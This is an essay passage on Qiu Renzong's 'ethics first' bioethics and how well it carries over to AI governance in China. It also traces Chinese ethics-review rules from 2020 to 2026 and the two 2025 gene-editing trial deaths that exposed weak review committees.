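Qiu himself does not seem to have applied the lesson to AI. Searches in Chinese and English for later writing on AI by Qiu, alone or with Lei or Zhai, found none, though search engines cover Chinese journals poorly and such a text may exist. His known views on AI therefore consist of a passage written with two co-authors and some remarks in Jia's panel. The rest of his work mostly concerns medicine. In an earlier Chinese essay on advanced life technologies, Qiu warned of a tendency to turn everything into a commodity and people into objects, and his first example was from assisted reproduction. Lei's main projects, as UESTC lists them, concern synthetic biology, biobanks and biomedical data. In 2023 Liao and colleagues, including Lei, again described emerging technologies as uncertain, likely to raise new ethical problems and open to both good and harmful use. That description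 fits AI well, but they were writing about biomedical research.

### The exchange with Yi Zeng and Duan Weiwen

Qiu joined people who worked on AI in Jia's panel discussion, which the *National Science Review* published in 2020. There he extended the principle that ethics comes first to all new technologies, "no matter what they are". He complained about policymakers who would postpone ethics or loosen the rules to move faster. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of science and technology at Qiu's academy, agreed and said that some scientists and officials still saw loose requirements as a competitive advantage. Duan added that many scientists thought they had already solved the safety problems and that public worry could harm research. The temptation to loosen rules is probably stronger in AI than in medicine, because a company can sell software around the world from whichever country restricts it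 least.

Yi Zeng, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained why AI might need a different approach. *Yi Zeng* (Jia, 2020) reported that Zeng had co-led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and served in expert groups at the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Zeng said that ethical guidelines in the life sciences set out how researchers should conduct experiments. AI ethics, he added, has to cover the whole life cycle of research, development and application, so "we must regulate not only AI researchers but also their products".

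This is a serious objection to Qiu, though Zeng did not present it as one. An ethics review committee's authority largely ends with the study it approves, so it has no obvious power over a product that millions of people use afterwards. Ji (2022), in *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology*, saw Chinese policy moving in Zeng's direction, from the professional ethics of researchers and engineers towards the ethical problems of new products in use.

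Duan supported "ethical thinking ahead" but wanted more than abstract norms. Duan said that before an algorithm comes into wide use, people must know whether it is transparent and interpretable, meaning that they can understand how it reaches its results. This gives reviewers something to test, but it is a very demanding condition. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large AI model arrives at an answer, so a strict version of Duan's test would keep all such models off the market.

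Qiu was hardest on his own profession. He said that Chinese ethicists had not studied AI in practice enough and that very few took part in the many international conferences on the subject. People who studied only history, he said, could not expect an audience. "You have no right to speak without investigation," he told the panel, adapting a famous line of Mao Zedong's.

Qiu's complaint was only partly fair. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* reports that Chinese scholars had published a great number of articles on AI ethics, though foreign scholars had paid little attention to the Chinese discussion. 侯 (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, surveyed work from July 2017 to January 2021 and devoted much of the survey to Confucian ethics for robots and whether AI is or could become a subject in its own right. Qiu was wrong if he meant that his colleagues wrote little about AI, but he had a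 better case if he meant that they wrote too little about the systems people were using. The complaint has since become dated. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng's group at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, with Duan among its advisers.

### Culture and international norms

Qiu wanted Chinese ethicists to take part in international debates, and he rejected the idea that Chinese culture excused them. In their essay, Qiu, Lei and Zhai flatly denied that an unbridgeable divide separated international guidelines from Chinese tradition, as some people had claimed. They pointed out that Chinese scholars had helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO's declaration on the human genome and the international guidelines for research on people. They also cited China's foreign policy maxim about seeking common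 ground while reserving differences.

In Jia's panel, Qiu also argued from genetics. The Human Genome Project had found that all ethnic groups are similar under the skin, which he took as evidence for Confucius's saying that human nature is similar and only practices drive people apart. He then drew two principles from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research that followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Research must be useful to society, with the risks as small and the benefits as large as possible. Participants must also give informed consent, which for Qiu included helping them understand what they were told. He called it "ridiculous" to reject such norms in the name of China's cultural characteristics.

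The genetic argument is weak, because people with similar genes can have very different morals. Mu-ming Poo, the neurobiologist who chaired the panel, had just given the example of abortion, on which people of different religions disagree. The appeal to Nuremberg is much more convincing, because the couples in He Jiankui's experiment had the same reason as anyone elsewhere to want the truth about what he was doing to their embryos.

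Qiu suggested that China draft a tentative standard based on existing foreign guidelines, invite experts from abroad to discuss it, and gradually turn it into binding rules suited to conditions in China.

This argument is harder to apply to AI. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* describes how Chinese AI guidelines share their main principles with those of other countries, but agreeing on principles is easy. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes both genuine concern for AI ethics and the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Qiu relied on the state to enforce ethical norms against researchers. A state that uses AI in ways that violate those norms has a reason not to enforce them.

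### Testing the analogy on a general-purpose model

The "ethics first" approach suits medical AI fairly well. A hospital testing a program that reads scans can write a protocol, enrol patients, ask for their consent and stop the trial if the program does badly. The approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model of 2026, because one system may write software, answer medical questions, teach children and carry out tasks on a computer, and its customers choose most of these uses.

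A general AI model clearly has the features that worried Qiu. In *Ethics and governance of general models*, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) discuss uncertain behaviour, false or unreliable output, bias, and threats to privacy and the environment. They also argue that models now mediate how people understand the world. Qiu's case for caution therefore applies to AI as well, but his procedures are harder to apply because he and his colleagues took them from medical research.

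For AI, the nearest equivalent to a gene-editing protocol is the developer's plan for training the model, including the data, the computing power and the tests. A committee could review that plan but would learn only a limited amount about the finished model, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training and customers find further uses later. A gene-editing protocol, by contrast, at least identifies the gene to be edited. A more useful document would state, before training, which tests the model must pass before release and what the developer will do if it fails.

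Qiu called for separate rules for each technology, but "AI" covers too many different things for one set of rules. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticizes people who want early, strict and comprehensive AI regulation for treating AI as uniform and ignoring differences in its stage of development, abilities and setting. Qiu could accept much of this criticism, since he also opposed generic rules, but he would have to divide AI by use as well as separate it from gene editing.

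A clinical trial has a list of participants, but a general-purpose model affects its users, the people whose writing it was trained on, and people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor asks it for advice. In Jia's panel, Zeng also mentioned workers who hand over their expertise to machines, and thought that society should compensate them and make sure they knew the risks. Ethics review committees would not ordinarily count these workers as research participants, although they may have more at stake than the users.

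A user who accepts a company's terms has far less understanding than the standard of consent Qiu took from Nuremberg requires. If uncertainty made valid consent to embryo editing impossible, it should also undermine consent to a model whose future uses nobody can list. A worker or patient also cannot escape the model's effects by refusing to use it.

For embryo editing, Qiu had been willing to presume that the future child would agree to escape a genetic disease. Presuming consent works when almost everyone would want the same thing, but not for AI, where an employer may gain from the same change that puts an employee out of work. Some public process has to settle such conflicts, and it can easily leave people out. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, wrote in *AI与伦理* (张, 2026) that older people and others with few digital skills have little access to the benefits of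 medical AI, and can also be excluded from the process of making and enforcing the rules.

In gene editing, embryo transfer is an obvious point for ethics review. An AI model has several such points, including the start of training, its first use inside the company, its release and every later update. Reviewers know least at the start, but by the time of release the company's own staff may have used the model for months. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, argued in the same article that putting ethics first cannot depend on review alone, because researchers still have to carry out what the committee approved. Liu also said that committees vary widely in competence and should hire independent advisers when they lack an expert in the field.

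In AI, the closest equivalent to embryo transfer is publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back, so approval beforehand is essential if the model could do grave harm. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict, correct or withdraw it. For such a model, continued testing and the power to change the rules are more important than a single approval before release, so Qiu's insistence on provisional rules is more useful here than it was for heritable editing.

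## New Chinese rules and the gene-editing deaths, 2019 to 2026

From 2020, China adopted many of the measures that Qiu Renzong and his colleagues had asked for in 2019, and by 2026 it had extended ethics review to AI. But two children died in Chinese gene-editing trials in 2025, and the public did not learn of either death until journalists investigated.

### New laws and review rules

Six measures correspond fairly closely to requests from 2019:

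| Measure | Closest request from 2019 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, 2020 | The State Council should take charge of scattered oversight | Agencies' responsibilities still overlap |
| Civil Code and Criminal Law changes, 2021 | Severe penalties | The ban on implanting edited embryos does not reach trials on patients |
| Opinions on science and technology ethics, 2022 | Ethical norms before anyone uses a technology | Institutions remain chiefly responsible for reviewing their own work |
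| Measures on ethics review of research involving people, 2023 | Proper consent, training and a record of each study | Officials need not approve the record |
| Regulation on new biomedical technologies, in force from May 2026 | Government monitoring of trials | Too recent to judge |
| National ethics society, November 2026 | Training and expert advice | Its announced tasks do not include inspecting research |

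The criminal law is the clearest improvement. Zou and colleagues explain that it now prohibits implanting an edited human embryo in a person or an animal, so prosecutors no longer have to treat such an experiment as unlicensed medical practice. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, still finds the link between criminal law and ethics review weak, and notes that police will struggle to gather evidence from such specialised work.

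The central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued the 2022 Opinions. They single out life science, medicine and AI for scrutiny, according to *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. "Ethics first" has since become official policy, but Xu, Liu and colleagues complain in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China* that some of the policies remain vague and unclear about how to carry them out.

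The 2023 measures respond most directly to He Jiankui's methods. Joy Zhang and Lei Ruipeng point out in their essay for The Hastings Center that the measures penalise anyone who fabricates a hospital's ethics review or uses it for research at another hospital. The measures also extend review to studies of embryos, tissue, health records and human behaviour, and for the first time require institutions to give their ethics committees enough money and staff.

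It is hard to say how much of this came from Qiu and his colleagues. Lei advised on drafting the 2023 measures, and Zhai Xiaomei was acting president of the health commission's ethics committee when they came out. Qiu's own part is less clear. The commission started revising its review rules within a couple of months of He's announcement, before the *Nature* comment appeared, so the comment did not prompt the revision, though it may have influenced it.

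### He Jiankui's return and the statement of March 2023

The new measures appeared while He Jiankui was looking for patients again. He finished his prison sentence in 2022 and that November announced a laboratory in Beijing for research on rare diseases. His first target was Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease, mostly in boys, that progressively weakens the muscles. He hoped to raise 50 million yuan, about $7.3 million, and to start clinical trials in March 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ban He Jiankui, creator of gene-edited babies, from experimenting on people*.

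On 11 February 2023 Joy Zhang and Lei held an online meeting where He had agreed to talk with Chinese bioethicists and other CRISPR scientists. About 110 people from 13 countries attended, but He would not discuss his past work or answer questions from the audience. Mainstream Chinese media then challenged his Duchenne plans for the first time, and he stopped advertising to patients online.

Three weeks later more than 200 Chinese scholars met to discuss the governance of genome editing, and Qiu was one of the main speakers. In a statement dated 5 March, Qiu and 17 others condemned He's refusal to reflect on his crime and his "misleading marketing hype". They asked the authorities to investigate whether he had broken the rules again and to improve the system for banning offenders from research. The English version, published in *Chinese academic community speaks out on He Jiankui again* (Zhai,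 2023), also calls for more transparent investigations of serious ethics violations, which Qiu had asked for in 2019.

Qiu told the South China Morning Post that patients' families would suffer if He Jiankui continued his work. "We feel that we can't let him go on like this," Qiu said. He Jiankui, in his view, should do no experiments on people and no genome editing of any kind. Peng Yaojin, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited an American precedent at the meeting. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the US government barred the trial's leader, James Wilson, from certain human trials for five years. Wilson turned to developing adeno-associated viruses, which can carry genes into cells. These viruses carried the gene editors in both fatal Chinese trials of 2025.

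Qiu called the new review measures good but incomplete. If private or even state-owned companies wanted to do research on people, he said, "there's no ethical review system to regulate them". Joy Zhang and Lei also found that the measures did not directly address privately funded research, although they bind institutes that collaborate with companies. They were also uneasy about a broad exemption for studies that use public data, anonymised data or existing samples. Universities and hospitals have codes of conduct to restrain such work, but private ventures may not.

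They also wrote that He Jiankui had exploited a weakness in local capacity, as some regions and institutions know far less than others about research ethics. The measures require training and funding, which should reduce this disparity if institutions actually provide them.

### Ethics review for AI

Companies working on AI are less likely to escape ethics review. On 20 March 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted trial measures on AI ethics review (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments*, 2026). The measures build on the 2022 Opinions and on separate 2023 rules for science and technology in general (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, 2026).

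An earlier draft, which appears in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required technology companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. The committee had to confirm that a system would not endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order. The second test protects the state, so a committee could use it to reject a system that does its users no harm.

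Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They also examine how developers choose training data. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) lists three kinds of project that need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
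- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A widely used chatbot could easily fall into the second group. The developer's own committee, or one it has hired, reviews the project first. Most organisations then apply to their local authorities for the expert review, while companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry. The experts reply within 30 days, and the first committee bases its final decision on their opinion. It must then recheck the project, generally at least every six months, and repeat the whole process if the risks change substantially.

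This is close to the tiered review that Zhai described for medicine. The repeated checks suit a technology whose abilities and uses change after approval, but six months is still a long interval for a product its developer may update every few weeks. The second review also depends on local authorities, whose competence varies in AI as it does in medicine.

The scheme is at an early stage. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). On 27 November a national science and technology ethics society opened at Fudan University in Shanghai, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions called for one. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) cites the risks of AI as one reason for founding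 it. The society will work on standards, advice and training.

### Mei's trial

In 2023, doctors diagnosed a four-year-old girl in Shanghai, known by the pseudonym Mei, with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome. A single-letter mutation in one gene had slowed her development. Her case was mild, and people with the syndrome typically live as long as anyone else, according to Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds*. Her parents worried that she would never live independently.

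In July 2023 they approached Qiu Zilong (a different person from Qiu Renzong), a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. He proposed correcting the letter with a base editor, a form of CRISPR that swaps one DNA letter for another. Viruses injected into Mei's spinal fluid would carry the editor to her brain. The edit would be somatic, meaning that it could not be inherited.

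The parents paid about $860,000, and Shanghai's official notice of 13 November 2026 shows where most of it went. The family donated 5.337 million yuan, mainly to a company that made the viruses and another that tested the treatment on large animals. They also gave individual researchers about 1.06 million yuan in money and gifts, including 900,000 yuan to a hospital researcher surnamed Yang, who became first author of the scientific paper. Qiu Zilong accepted liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan. According to Live Science, Chinese law forbids researchers to charge for an unproven therapy.

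Xinhua Hospital, which belongs to the medical school, had to approve the trial. Its ethics review committee found the evidence on toxicity and safety insufficient and asked for more, but approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving it. The results of a monkey study arrived in February. Four treated monkeys had moderate to severe liver damage, and one of them also had kidney damage. Qiu Zilong's team did not promptly pass the safety report to the doctor in charge of the trial.

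Mei and her parents signed the consent papers on 20 February. The children's version included the line "Your 'book' has a small mistake," according to Borrell (2026), in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*. Jane Qiu (2026) writes in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that the adult form did not warn of death, but the Shanghai investigators found that it mentioned serious complications without drawing attention to the risk of death. The parents say that nobody discussed that risk with them. In recordings they made, Qiu Zilong promised "no safety catastrophes".

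Doctors injected the viruses on 24 March 2025. Mei developed a fever and signs of kidney damage, and she died on 31 March. Two days later the ethics committee held an emergency meeting. It attributed her death to thrombotic microangiopathy, a clotting disorder that the gene therapy had caused, and called for an end to the study.

The committee did not make the death public. In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 for poor oversight and for failing to register the trial as commercially sponsored research. The fine was less than half a percent of what the family had paid. On 18 February 2026 *Nature* published the team's animal research in a paper that mentioned neither Mei's death nor her family's money. Chinese media celebrated it as "a world-class breakthrough". Her parents, afraid that other families would want the same treatment, asked the university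 for a retraction and an investigation, but it refused.

*Science* and the watchdog Retraction Watch published Borrell's investigation on 23 July 2026. Steven Gray, who designs gene therapy viruses at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, told Borrell that the treatment "shouldn't have gone to trial". *Nature* said it had not known about the human trial. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the journal and the university opened inquiries within a week.

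The city's investigators found undisclosed conflicts of interest and methods that differed from the paper's description, but no fabricated data. Shanghai dismissed Qiu Zilong and Yang and barred both from publicly run research programmes for five years. The doctor in charge of the trial lost his post as head of the hospital's research department, and the head of the ethics committee's office was also removed. The committee's chair, who had also been a vice-president of the hospital, received a serious warning from the Communist Party. The notice mentions no criminal charges.

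### The HuidaGene death

The second death became public two weeks after the first. HuidaGene Therapeutics, a Shanghai company, had tested a gene-editing treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in boys aged four to eight. The fourth and last participant received a high dose and died in August 2025 of acute respiratory distress after a severe immune reaction, according to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026). The company disclosed the death on 5 August 2026, after a months-long investigation by the American outlet STAT.

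HuidaGene said that the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies had received a report of the death on time, and that it had submitted its analysis for peer review in January 2026. The journal *Cell* published the findings in October. National Business Daily's report on the two deaths (2026) is less favourable to the company. The first boy, on a low dose, had produced only traces of the intended protein, so the company raised the dose to about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight. Its former chief executive, Lu Yingming, acknowledged that such doses were known to risk serious side effects. He left the company after failing to persuade it to publish a full account.

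There may be more such cases. Several researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose adverse events, and the anonymous founder of a rare-disease organisation said she knew of other unreported deaths. Nobody can check these claims without the names of the trials.

### Evading review and passing it

He Jiankui evaded review with a forged approval, whereas a committee at a leading hospital did approve Mei's trial. In *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, Joy Zhang told McCarthy that Mei's case was "much more worrying" than He's because the scientists were well established and worked at one of China's most prestigious universities. He Jiankui was little known and worked at a new university.

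Qiu Zilong may also have been one of He's sternest critics. A Shanghai neuroscientist of that name wrote the open letter that more than 120 Chinese scientists signed in November 2018. The neuroscientist accused He of "conducting experiments on humans without proving it's safe", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn 'crazy' and 'unethical' gene-editing experiment*. He is probably the same man, but the only evidence is that the name, field and city match. If so, he knew when he took Mei's case that a treatment should be shown to be safe before it is tried on humans.

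In an interview with Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, on 8 August 2026, Qiu Renzong said that the researchers had not put the safety of participants first and that the ethics review committee had become a rubber stamp. The Shanghai findings, three months later, support both judgements. The committee had identified the missing evidence but gave its approval anyway, which is harder to excuse than overlooking the problem.

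The treatment was somatic editing for disease, which Qiu Renzong had accepted since 2016. His example then was Layla Richards, who had no other treatment left, whereas Mei was not dying. For a child with a mild condition and a normal life expectancy, even a small risk of death needs a very strong justification, and the monkey results suggested that the risk was not small.

Foreign influence does not explain the failure either. A comment signed "Renzong Qiu" under Joy Zhang and Lei's 2023 essay had complained that they overlooked ethics dumping and the role of Michael Deem, He Jiankui's American supervisor, in He's experiment. The Shanghai notice, however, mentions no foreign researcher.

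Mei's case is a better argument for tiered review than He's was, because Qiu Zilong's team did apply for approval. But everyone on the committee that reviewed the application worked for the hospital that would carry out the trial. The committee's chair was one of the hospital's leaders, and the doctor in charge of the trial ran the hospital's research department. Outside reviewers would have had less reason to favor the hospital's doctors, and could have insisted on seeing the monkey data. They might still have approved the trial without it, as the hospital's committee did.

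Both fatal trials were investigator-initiated, so researchers needed a hospital's approval to start them but not the national drug regulator's. More than a thousand such trials of cell and gene therapies have enrolled over 30,000 people since 2015. Xiao Xiao, the chairman of a gene therapy company, told National Business Daily that comparable trials with the regulator's approval had caused no deaths. His claim suggests that national review helps, but it is weak evidence because a death can stay hidden for a year.

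The regulation in force since 1 May 2026 places investigator-initiated trials under a national framework and requires researchers to report adverse reactions. In BioNews' *Child dies after experimental genome editing in China*, the geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge said there was hope the regulation would prevent similar cases. Calvin Ho, a legal scholar at Monash University, told McCarthy that it was speculation to say whether such rules would have made a difference to Mei. They might have made the hospital more careful before the injection. The hospital's committee knew of her death within two days, and HuidaGene says it reported its own case on time. Nobody published either report, so other families considering gene therapy learned nothing from them.
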